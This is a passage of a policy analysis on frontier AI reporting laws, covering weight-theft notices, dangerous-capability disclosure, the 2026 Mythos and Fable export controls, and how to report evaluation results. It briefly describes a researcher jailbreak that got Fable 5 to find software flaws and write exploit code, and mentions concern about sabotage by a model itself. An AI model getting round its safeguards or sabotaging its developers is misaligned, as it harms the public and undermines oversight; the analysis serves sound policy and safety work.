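California's law requires developers to report unauthorized access to weights only if it leads to death or injury, and then gives them 15 days, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*. Suppose a foreign agency steals a model in January and uses it in November to attack a hospital network, and patients die. Even if the developer knew about the theft in January, its duty to report begins only in November, and only if somebody connects the deaths to the stolen model. By then, the report can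 do little to prevent harm. New York's law is similar but allows only 72 hours. The EU Code is much better on this point because it requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights, within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House of Representatives, would require developers to report "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights even if no physical harm resulted. A developer would have 72 hours from when it knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. The bill defines a model weight as a single numerical parameter, so the theft of part of a model would count. This matters for slow thefts, because an intruder caught after taking one gigabyte a day for 30 days would have only 3 percent of the model in the example.

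The drawback is that any unauthorized access counts, even when nothing is taken, so an engineer who opens the wrong folder would trigger a report. An exception for accidental access by staff, where the logs show that nobody copied or changed anything, would remove most of these cases.

Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, also in the House of Representatives, adds attempted theft, with a deadline of seven days or less. An attempt counts if the developer "reasonably assesses" that it had a "credible prospect of obtaining," presumably the weights, though the sentence omits the object. It is also unclear whether this test applies only to attempts or also to unauthorized access and theft. A clearer version would cover all unauthorized access and theft, and "any attempt that had a credible prospect of obtaining model weights." The limit on attempts is worth keeping because large companies constantly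 face attempted intrusions, and most never come close to obtaining the weights.

The same bill has a near-miss clause for likely incidents that only luck prevented. The clause would probably apply if a company left a file of weights on a public server for a week and nobody downloaded it. It would not apply if the developer's own defenses stopped an attack.

| Instrument | Theft with no physical harm | Serious attempt that fails | Quiet weakening of security |
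|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Commerce proposal | Only in answers to the bureau's questions | Only in answers to the bureau's questions | Yes, but only in the quarterly cycle |
| California SB 53 | No | No | Only if the company changes or breaks its published framework |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, within 5 days | Only if it amounts to a serious breach | Not as an incident, though the company must keep meeting its stated security goal |
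| FRONTIER Act | Yes, within 72 hours | Only if the intruder reached the weights | Sometimes, through published changes or a yearly audit |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes, within 7 days | Yes | Only if luck alone prevented a serious incident |

No instrument in the table specifically requires developers to report weaker protection promptly. The extra copy, the higher data limit and the longer list of people with access would mostly go unreported until someone exploited them.

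Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to keep a disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department and renew it by the date of any transfer of ownership of a frontier model. The penalty for failing to do so would be $10,000 a day. The statement would have to give the developer's name, offices, major owners and contacts. The department would have to add questions to the form to find out which models the developer has or who is buying one. The renewal requirement would not apply when a developer keeps ownership of a model but gives another company a copy to run.

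### Would a published framework reveal the change?

California requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to Kodama and Chen. The FRONTIER Act would impose a similar requirement for "nonpublic" weights. It would also require large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their frameworks, and California's law has a similar requirement.

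California's text refers to transfer "by internal or external parties," so a framework there has to deal with insiders. The FRONTIER Act's clause omits those words. It is broad enough to include insiders, but a company could more easily publish a framework that barely mentioned them.

Anthropic's 2025 change to its security standard is a good test of these duties. Version 2.2 of the company's published safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on May 14, 2025, and amended ASL-3, the security standard for its more dangerous models. The earlier version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that the standard had to stop. The new version excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider, defined in a footnote as someone with lasting access to systems that process model weights, or the ability to request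 temporary access. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company put ASL-3 into effect later that month with the release of Claude Opus 4.

So the standard still covered employees who would first have to break into the relevant systems, but no longer covered those best placed to steal the weights. RAND's SL3 covers insider threats without this exception.

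Anthropic argued in the policy's changelog that the main weapons danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It said the relatively few employees able to steal the model did not change the risk much. For models that could automate AI research, the company worried more about sabotage by the model itself than about theft. This argument is reasonable for amateurs but weaker for states, because a state might need to bribe only one employee and would not need to share the model with anyone.

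The 30-day duty would have achieved little here, because Anthropic published the new text and its reasons voluntarily. If it had wanted to avoid explaining the change, it could have argued that the change was not material. Its public log, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, calls the change "a minor revision" (Anthropic, 2026). The FRONTIER Act defines a material modification as a "significant change" and leaves the criteria to a later regulation. That regulation should state that removing a class of attackers from a security standard is always a material modification.

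More importantly, a justification would not show officials how many employees fell into the excluded group or whether the company had relaxed any actual control. It may not have relaxed any. When Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version in 2026, it wrote that it had been working to improve its ASL-3 safeguards ever since activating them. A company can also weaken its security without changing its framework. For example, if it lets 100 engineers request access to the weights instead of 50, it doubles the number of employees who might be able to steal them.

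The FRONTIER Act's yearly outside audit would help with some of this, because the auditor must describe material departures from the framework. But the audit could come almost a year after the change, and giving 50 more engineers access to the weights isn't a departure if the framework doesn't limit the number. Binding frameworks also give companies a reason to keep their promises vague, or to amend them shortly before breaking them. A confidential notice of changes in actual protection avoids both problems.

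### Incidents that do not reach the weights

In some security incidents, an intruder gets closer to the weights but does not reach them, and a drafter has to decide which of these incidents should require an event report. For example, outsiders might enter a developer's business systems through a supplier's software and read salary records and internal messages, but reach no weights or source code.

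Suppose a developer finds that one of its engineers has hidden a recording device in an executive conference room, but its logs show no sign that anyone has accessed the weights.

On these facts, neither event would count as unauthorized access to weights under California's law or the FRONTIER Act. Moran's bill would cover them as attempted theft only if an investigation showed that someone had tried to get the weights and had a realistic chance of succeeding. The EU Code's category is wider than theft of weights, so it might cover the intrusion into the business systems if the intrusion was serious enough.

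The weights trigger should not cover every office burglary and stolen laptop. But stealing weights usually takes several steps, and RAND's list of attack methods includes exposed credentials, weak suppliers and eavesdropping. Internal messages may contain a password or a discussion of which server is missing updates. A recording of an executive meeting might reveal plans for a new data center.

The developer should file a change notice if the incident gave anyone information or access that makes the weights materially easier to steal, because its protection has then fallen even though no weights have moved. If the internal messages contained only salary discussions, no notice would be due. For the recording device, the answer would depend on what it picked up and what else the engineer could reach. The company may need a week or two to find out, so the duty should allow time to investigate.

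These rules don't cover the know-how behind models, such as a better training method. This know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and someone can pass it on in a brief conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal it and proposes another set of five levels. A rival that learned such a method would still have to train its own model, so the loss would take longer to cause harm. A reporting trigger is also much harder to write for know-how, because access logs don't record what a visitor overheard. A first reporting rule can reasonably cover only weights.

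### Copying a model through its outputs

A rival can also imitate a model without entering the developer's systems, by asking it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. RAND lists this method, called distillation, among the ways to attack weights. The result can be similar to stealing them, since the rival gets much of the model's ability at a fraction of the cost.

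Neither House bill would treat distillation as theft of weights. Moran's bill defines weights as parameters "or other internal artifacts" sufficient to reproduce the model, and answers sent to a customer are not internal. The FRONTIER Act's definition is narrower still. Excluding distillation is probably right, because a distilled model is an imperfect copy, the rival still has to pay for training, and the developer can use safeguards to withhold the most dangerous answers. A company also cannot easily tell a distiller from a legitimate heavy user. A five-day or 72-hour deadline would make little sense for a campaign that may build up over months through thousands of accounts.

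Distillation should still be listed separately, because only the developer can see the pattern of requests, and officials would want to know if a foreign competitor was responsible. The trigger for reporting could be a coordinated effort that uses false identities or evades access limits, on a scale that could transfer a substantial part of the model's ability. The developer could report the largest campaigns as they occur and summarize the rest every quarter.

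The danger also depends on the model. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped a commitment to protect its ASL-2 models, its less dangerous class, against distillation. Anthropic said these models did not yet have potentially harmful abilities. The same reasoning supports limiting the reporting duty to models that the developer has already reported as having a dangerous capability.

### Models with public weights

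Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, RAND points out, there is no value in securing particular copies. Nobody needs to steal the weights, and it would be impossible to list everyone who has a copy. The duties on custody and theft should therefore end for that version of the model.

Publishing a model's weights is the largest possible change of custody, and it can't be reversed. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification, which requires the same published report as a new model. A report due only at release gives officials no time to prepare, so a drafter who wants them to have warning should ask for confidential notice some weeks earlier. Requiring notice need not include a power to forbid the release.

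The FRONTIER Act limits its framework clause to nonpublic weights but does not limit its definition of an incident this way. On a literal reading, someone who downloads a public model and breaks its license might have "unauthorized access" to the weights. Adding "nonpublic" to the definition would fix this. The exemption for public weights should apply only to the exact version the developer published, because a company may release one version of a model and keep a more capable one, or one without safeguards, that still needs protection.

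### Whether the reports would help a thief

The most serious objection to this reporting is that descriptions of defenses are worth stealing. Commerce acknowledged in its proposal that the information would be "extremely sensitive." A government file covering every leading developer would be more useful to a spy than any one developer's records, because it would show which company was weakest. Change notices are riskier still, because a spy could use them to learn when a protection is off and time an attack accordingly.

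Whether a report would help an attacker depends on how much detail the rule demands. Broad statements are fairly safe, and companies already publish some. Anthropic stated in its 2025 policy that its ASL-3 standard did not cover state programs that specifically targeted the company. A foreign intelligence service would learn little from a confidential form that said the same. But an attacker could directly use network diagrams, the names of security products and the exact settings of a data limit, and an official in Washington could do very little with them.

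A drafter can require developers to report security results while keeping the security designs at the company. The developer would report the class of attacker it expects to stop, the number of people with access to the weights, the countries where the weights are held, a range for the copying time, and the date and outcome of the last outside test. Inspectors who needed more detail could read it on the company's premises. The FRONTIER Act already allows developers to make their yearly auditors read material on site and to restrict note-taking and copying.

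When a company should report a change depends on whether the change was planned. If it plans to raise a data limit or move a copy of the weights, it can give notice beforehand and describe how it will compensate for any added risk. If a protection fails unexpectedly, the company's first notice need only identify the model and the severity of the problem, and the company can explain the failure after repairing it. The agency must store these reports securely. Without them, officials would have to guess which companies could withstand an attack by a foreign intelligence service, even though that service could find out by attempting one.

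## Reporting newly discovered dangerous capabilities

When a developer finds a dangerous new capability in its own model, usually only people with access to that model can use the capability until a rival trains a similar model or a thief copies the weights. The national security case for reporting is that defenders who are told about the capability can prepare before then.

### What defenders can do with the time

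*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts, lists many possible responses to a newly discovered dangerous capability. Agencies could use the model to find flaws in the software that runs power grids, so that engineers can fix them. They could also test other developers' models for the same capability, warn allies, or ask intelligence services to watch for foreign versions. These measures help only while attackers don't know the capability exists or can't get a model that has it.

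A software maker can often fix a flaw within weeks, but some defenses take much longer. In the paper's biological scenario, an AI tool designs proteins that look unlike those of any known pathogen but have the same dangerous functions. Companies that sell synthetic DNA would miss these designs because they generally screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences. Scientists would have to develop screening that doesn't rely on similarity, and in the scenario they have 6 to 12 months before many more people could build such a tool.

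Suppose they have nine months and the new screening takes eight. If the developer reports in the first week, the screening is ready in time. If officials learn of the ability from a quarterly summary three months later, the screening is ready two months too late.

The argument is weaker where no defense could be ready in time, as with industrial equipment that owners replace every 20 or 30 years. It is also weaker where the developer can warn the defenders itself. A company that finds a flaw in a web browser can tell the browser's maker. But it can't find out whether a foreign military is already exploiting the flaw, or order a federal agency to update its computers.

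### Most rules wait for an incident

Neither California nor New York requires a developer to report a dangerous ability when it discovers one. Their laws, like the proposed FRONTIER Act, require developers to report incidents, and discovering that a model could shut down a chemical plant is not an incident. California and the FRONTIER Act also require periodic summaries of the risks from internal use, which could mention the discovery, but up to three months late. The FRONTIER Act requires a public report on a new model only at release, so a company that keeps the model internal never has to publish one. Even the 2023 executive order did not require companies to run particular tests or report that particular abilities had emerged, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*.

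Moran's House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, is the exception. One clause covers abilities that could materially enable or accelerate cyberattacks on important software, industrial systems or critical infrastructure. Another covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Both apply only if the help comes "at a scale, speed, or level of sophistication" that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Developers must report within seven days, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of serious harm.

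The weapons clause is narrower than the cyber clause because it covers only help to "actors that would not otherwise possess such capabilities." It would cover a model that teaches a novice to grow a pathogen. But a state with a weapons program already has the capabilities, so a model that halved the program's development time might fall outside the clause. The cyber clause has no such limit, so it would cover help to expert hackers. A drafter concerned with hostile states should remove the limit from the weapons clause.

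The bill's trigger for reporting also needs to change. A developer must report once it knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity "has occurred," which suits a theft but not an ability, because an ability doesn't occur on a particular day. The duty should start when the developer first has reason to believe that the model has the ability. The duty also applies only to models that the Commerce Department has designated. If the department designates them by name, an unreleased model that it has never heard of won't be covered. It should designate them by description, so that new models that fit the description are covered automatically.

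#### When an ability is new

A reporting rule that covers only new abilities has to define "new." The obvious case is a model that can do something none of the company's earlier models could. An old model can also gain an ability when someone gives it better tools. And an ability that only experts could draw out may become available to beginners, which matters because there are many more beginners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's 2026 tests in which engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to take over a computer remotely and had a complete, working attack the next morning. A developer should report all of these changes, but not a second demonstration of something it has already reported.

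### Choosing the wording

#### A named list or a general standard

In interviews with O'Brien and colleagues, many experts independently complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague wording can lead to too many reports or too few. Under Moran's bill, the penalty could reach $2 million for each day of a continuing violation, so a company with a cautious lawyer would report anything that "could" help an attacker. Another company might hold back a doubtful case because it feared that a report outside the definition would have no legal protection.

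A list of named capabilities gives engineers something specific to check. An entry might read "finds and exploits, without human help, a previously unknown flaw in the current version of a major operating system." Hastings-Woodhouse recommends this kind of precision, along with the tests that developers should use. But the writers of a list have to foresee the danger. The 2023 order named mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control, and someone using that list might not have thought to report a new mathematical attack on encryption.

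The statute should probably set a general standard, with a list of examples that the agency updates. Under Moran's bill, which allows something similar, Commerce would have to describe the reporting categories clearly and could add other dangerous capabilities by rulemaking. Rulemaking can take months, so the general standard should also apply to dangers not yet listed.

#### Absolute ability or gain over existing tools

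A test for dangerous capabilities can be absolute, based only on whether the model can do something dangerous, or relative, based on how much the model adds to what people can already do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a scale for judging jailbreaks that the company is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The first of its four criteria is "capability gain", and a jailbreak scores low if widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same thing. The other criteria are the number of attack tasks the jailbreak opens up, the effort needed to turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could obtain the technique.

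The relative test avoids pointless reports, but its baseline rises with each better public model. Suppose a developer must report a model that is twice as good as the best public tool, and each new public model is 30 percent better than the last. No model would ever have to be reported, even though five models would increase the ability 3.7-fold (1.3^5). Some of the experts interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues worried about this kind of gradual growth.

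A fixed baseline solves the problem. If the developer compares each model with the tools available on a set date, the third model is 2.2 times better (1.3^3) and requires a report. The agency should move the date forward only after defenders have dealt with what the newer tools can do.

#### With or without safeguards

Developers add safeguards to a finished model, so the same model can look harmless or dangerous depending on which version is tested. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released together in June 2026, share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has classifiers, additional AI systems that block requests likely to help an attacker. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released only to selected organizations. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, while Fable 5 gives attackers no unique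 advantage.

The capability report should describe what the model can do without safeguards, because a thief who copied the weights could probably remove them. It should also state which safeguards keep the public from using the capability. After that, the developer needs to notify officials again only if a safeguard fails badly enough to expose that capability. This would include a jailbreak that enables a whole class of attacks, but not one that produces a single harmless answer.

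Taken together, these choices suggest a trigger along the following lines:

> A developer must notify the agency when it has reason to believe that one of its models, without safeguards, could materially help someone carry out a serious attack, and that this help would go materially beyond both what the developer has already reported and what public tools offered on the baseline date.

### Leaving a buffer before the pause level

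Officials should learn of a growing capability before it is dangerous enough to justify stopping work on the model. Hastings-Woodhouse makes this argument for a hypothetical project in which the U.S. government builds advanced AI and technical staff report to the project's leaders. Staff would have to report a capability at a level well below the one at which development or deployment would pause. If the two levels were the same, the leaders would first hear of the danger on the day they had to decide whether to stop.

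The reasoning carries over to private companies, and a drafter can estimate how large the buffer should be. If an ability doubles every d months and officials need L months to check a report and prepare, the reporting level should be

R = P × 2^(−L/d)

where P is the pause level. Suppose testers count how many working attacks a model produces in a fixed set of attempts, and the company would pause at 100. If the count doubles every three months and officials need six months, the developer should report at 25.

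The weakness of this approach is that it assumes capabilities grow steadily. Carlini and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 try to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks when they repeated the experiment. On the invented scale above, a developer would have passed both the reporting level and the pause level with one model. Testing a model several times during training would catch some of these jumps earlier. A lower reporting level would also help, though officials would receive more reports about abilities that never became dangerous.

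The buffer also depends on officials treating the reporting level differently from the pause level. If companies expect every report to bring an order to stop, they will delay their reports.

#### Five-day notices and forecasts

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, proposed two additions to the Commerce Department's 2024 rule. Developers would have to report "any major capability improvements that have imminent implications for national defense" within five days instead of waiting for the next quarterly notice. They would also have to estimate when they or others would develop models with certain dangerous capabilities, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

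The five-day notice would have closed a serious gap in the Commerce proposal, but the word "imminent" weakens the early warning. A company could decide that a capability two steps short of causing a disaster had no imminent implications, and so not give notice. Moran's bill handles this better because it uses imminence only to shorten the deadline.

Forecasts could warn officials about a dangerous capability before anyone discovers it. Wasil and colleagues propose that a government emergency unit make its own forecasts and set "triggers" in advance for activating emergency plans. If several companies estimated a 50 percent chance that a model would be able to attack power grids within a year, officials could start rehearsing their response immediately.

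Companies have reasons to distort such estimates, upward to impress investors or downward to avoid regulation. Even honest estimates may be wrong. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to attack software, and the ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. A month earlier, the company had described Opus 4.6 as much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Companies should therefore give their forecasts as probabilities with dates, so that officials can check them later. If a company gives ten developments a 10 percent chance each and five of them happen, officials should place less weight on its next forecast.

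### Who passes the warning on

A software maker, a hospital regulator and an intelligence agency may all need to act on the same discovery, and the developer probably won't know whom to call at each. O'Brien and colleagues propose a process adapted from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately so it can prepare a fix before the public finds out.

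A "finder," who could be the developer, an outside tester or an independent researcher, discovers a dangerous capability and reports it to a single "coordinator." The coordinator, preferably a government office with its own technical experts, judges how serious the report is and sends it to the "defenders" who can act on it. Each kind of danger has a lead agency. The paper suggests the Department of Health and Human Services for biological weapons and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for cyberattacks. The coordinator would alert the White House to the gravest threats.

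The paper estimates that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, which is cheap if even one leads to a timely defense. The estimate excludes the defenders' own work, which is likely to cost far more.

Outsiders can report directly, which is an advantage over Moran's bill. The bill would require only developers to report, so officials might not hear about a capability that a university researcher had found. But an outside report needs checking, because the finder may not know what other models can do. The coordinator should show the report to the developer and have a government tester repeat the experiment before anyone takes drastic action.

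### The Mythos models in 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The company said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. Carlini and colleagues reported that a thousand runs searching OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other findings.

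More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. These recipients could look for flaws in their own systems before anyone else had a comparable model.

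The company also told the government. Its announcement mentioned "ongoing discussions" with U.S. officials but gave no dates. That month an Anthropic official said the company had briefed CISA and the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026) reports that chief information officers from federal agencies attended briefings on May 7 and 8, and that members of the House Homeland Security Committee had one in mid-May.

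These briefings did not quickly lead to defensive work at CISA, the main cyber defense agency. CISA still had no access to the model two weeks after the announcement, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Federal technology leaders complained privately that the White House's cyber office had not explained how to use the model to search for flaws, according to Defense One (2026). By early July, CISA was using Mythos to search government software for flaws, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic's Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). That was three months after the announcement and even longer after Anthropic first saw what the model could do in internal use.

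A seven-day reporting duty would have let officials start earlier, but it would not have given CISA access to the model or trained its staff. Anthropic was also willing to talk. The stronger argument for a duty is that the next company to build such a model may prefer to say nothing.

#### The export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it received a letter three days later, at 5:21 p.m., requiring it to cut off access to the models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

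The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export license for particular items. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on an existing export regulation and a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export.

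The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could find the same flaws and write the same code. The Amazon method therefore added nothing dangerous relative to what those models could already do.

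An administration official instead blamed the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The government did have some reason to worry, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, and a small flaw in Fable 5's safeguards could have been the first sign of a larger one.

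A few hours of testing could have shown how much the Amazon method exposed. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that the decision had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. KIRO 7 reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the administration to withdraw the order, arguing that it could help U.S. adversaries more than it hurt them.

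On June 26 Commerce allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company also promised to notify the government when someone finds a significant jailbreak, and to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Both promises are voluntary, and other developers have no duty to match them.

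### A new attack on encryption

Sometimes an answer the model has already produced is itself dangerous. Suppose a developer's unreleased model finds a new attack on lattice cryptography, which protects messages with mathematical problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Governments are adopting lattice cryptography because large quantum computers, if they are built, could break much of the encryption now in use.

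Suppose also that the attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time. If the number of steps grows exponentially with the problem size n, as 2^n, a problem of size 1,024 takes 2^1024 steps. If it grows quasi-polynomially, for example as n^(log₂ n), the same problem takes 1,024^10, or 2^100, steps. That is a huge reduction, but 2^100 is about a one followed by 30 zeros, still far too many steps for any practical computer. A real system may also depend on a different lattice problem from the one the algorithm solves.

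Even if the developer could show that the mathematics was correct, it would not know whether the attack endangered anyone. Only specialists could determine that, by working out whether the systems in use rely on the problem the algorithm solves, how many steps a real attack would take, and how far other people might improve the method.

A developer in this position can't wait until it knows how serious the result is, because it may need outside help to find out. It should therefore have to report once it has only a reason to believe the danger is serious. Within days, the developer could tell the agency which type of encryption the result concerns and ask for specialists to assess it. If the specialists found no practical threat, the agency could close the file and the developer could publish.

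Moran's cyber clause probably does not cover such a result. The clause refers to "capabilities," but a proof is a model's output. The difference matters because the attack would still work if the company deleted the model. Drafters should add dangerous findings to the clause, including attack methods and weapon designs.

Officials can warn the public without revealing a finding. If the specialists found a practical threat, the agency could urge organizations to switch to another type of encryption sooner than planned, without explaining how the attack worked. Even an early warning would not protect encrypted messages that an adversary has already recorded, because the adversary can keep them and decrypt them later.

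### Whether a report could spread the danger

A report might leak, and even a vague one could do harm. A rival that learns a model can design a certain kind of weapon knows that the effort is worthwhile. The number of recipients therefore matters as much as the amount of detail. A biological finding might go to a handful of specialists, while a finding about common software has to reach many companies to be useful.

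O'Brien and colleagues would leave out the model's design, its training data and the techniques used to train or fine-tune it. Defenders rarely need to know how a company created a capability, but a foreign developer could use that information to reproduce it.

A developer can also prove what it knew without revealing it. For many of the unfixed flaws, Carlini and colleagues published a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from a document. Nobody can practically work backward from the hash to the document, and changing a single letter of the document produces a different hash. A company could send the agency a brief notice with the hash of its full technical account and keep the account itself. If officials later asked for the account, they could use the hash to check that the company had not changed it.

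Some reports could put the sender in legal danger. A model might work out classified facts about nuclear weapons, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that receiving or mishandling such information can be a crime. Testing for a capability may also be illegal if it involves making a banned substance. A reporting law should give staff a secure way to submit such findings and protect them from prosecution for reporting in good faith. It should not authorize staff to make banned substances, which they can leave to a government laboratory.

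### Whether reports will lead to restrictions

Companies may fear that they will lose a product if they report honestly. To address this, Moran's bill would bar governments from using a report to regulate or penalize the developer that sent it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, says it would give the government information about dangerous capabilities "without dictating how companies innovate," according to the Office of Rep. Moran. But another provision exempts the use of reports to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a national security risk. Commerce could argue that this exemption covers an order like the one of June 12.

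The June controls give companies some reason to be wary of disclosure, since officials probably would not have reacted so strongly to the Amazon report if Anthropic had not already told them how dangerous Mythos was. But the controls came two months after that disclosure, and the immediate cause was a finding by another company's researchers. Anthropic could not have prevented that finding by staying silent, and officials would have had less information to judge it.

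The government should limit how it acts on reports rather than promise never to act on them, because it has to be able to stop an imminent attack it learns about. Before restricting a model on the basis of a report, the agency could be required to obtain a written technical assessment, compare the model with those already on the market, and give the developer 48 hours to respond. It could skip these steps only if serious harm was already under way or likely within that time. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." If these steps had been required in June, Commerce would have had to test the weaker models before it sent the letter.

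## Reporting evaluation results

If a developer reports only the dangerous capabilities it has found, officials can't tell whether it looked for any others. A report of evaluation results therefore also covers the dangerous tasks the model attempted but failed.

### Why officials need the negative results

Suppose a developer tests its newest model every quarter by having it make 100 attempts to break into a simulated power company. The model succeeds twice in January, 7 times in April and 22 times in July. If the developer must send a capability notice at 50 successes, none of these results requires one. But the number is roughly tripling each quarter, so officials who had all three results would expect a model to pass 50 by October. They could not see this trend without the reassuring January result. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) give a similar reason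 for reporting, which is to let government monitor advanced capabilities and respond as they emerge.

Results also let officials check a company's claim that its model is safe. Instead of taking the claim on trust, they can ask whether the tests were hard enough to find a danger. In its 2024 proposal in the Federal Register, the Commerce Department wanted test results partly to decide how far defense suppliers could use a model, since an unreliable one could cause fatal accidents in military equipment.

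The case for reporting evaluation results to government is stronger for unreleased models than for released ones, because developers already publish some results for released models and government testers can try those models themselves. It is also stronger for results that a company would prefer to keep quiet. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that companies' own reporting was weak where negative findings could damage their reputation or attract regulation. The study covered subjects such as environmental impact, privacy and labor, but companies have the same motive to withhold bad results from weapons evaluations.

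Even complete evaluation results can't prove that a model is safe. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that red-teaming can prove a weakness exists but gives no concrete assurance of safety.

### What a reader needs to interpret a score

A model that solved 5 percent of a set of hacking tasks could be nearly harmless or alarming, so the reader needs to know how the developer ran the test.

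| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version | The developer may test an early version, train it further and release something more capable |
| Safeguards on or off | A model that refuses a request can look like one that is unable to carry it out |
| Tools | A model that can run code and search the web may succeed where the same model without tools fails |
| Attempts and computing allowed | More tries and longer reasoning usually raise the score |
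| Effort to draw out the ability | A month of work on prompts and fine-tuning may uncover an ability that an afternoon would miss |
| Human baseline | A score of 30 percent means more if experts score 20 than if students score 90 |
| Uncertainty | Two successes in ten attempts and 200 in 1,000 give the same percentage, but the second figure is far more reliable |

METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) suggests that the Commerce Department request the results of "uplift" studies, which compare how well people plan an attack with and without a model's help. It also suggests that companies report the participants' experience, the time they had, the types of questions, and whether the company had trained the model not to refuse harmful requests. If the participants were biology students with two hours each, for example, the study would reveal little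 about what a trained scientist could do with the model in six months.

METR also noticed an awkward phrase in the Commerce proposal, which asked what companies had done to "improve performance" on red-team tests. On a test of bioweapons skills, better performance means a more dangerous model. A reporting form should therefore specify whether a high score is good or bad.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a more detailed standard for reports on chemical and biological tests, with 28 criteria in six categories. It argues that published reports often contain too little information for an outsider to judge how good the tests were. An agency could adopt such a checklist instead of writing its own, but would need similar ones for tests related to cyberattacks and loss of control.

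#### Why twenty failures prove little

Suppose a model makes 20 independent attempts to write a working attack and fails every time. Its true success rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. The highest rate that is still consistent with the result, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

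The developer can therefore rule out only success rates above about 14 percent. To rule out rates above 1 percent, it would need about 300 attempts without a success.

Low rates matter because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

or about 40 percent. The two calculations can also be combined. An attacker whose success rate is 14 percent would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 78 percent of the time. So a report of "no successes in 20 attempts" is compatible with a model that would probably give a patient attacker what they want.

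The number of attempts allowed per task also affects the reported score. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), some weapons tests use "pass@5" scoring, which normally counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt would score about 23 percent, so a developer could make the same model look much more or less capable by changing the scoring.

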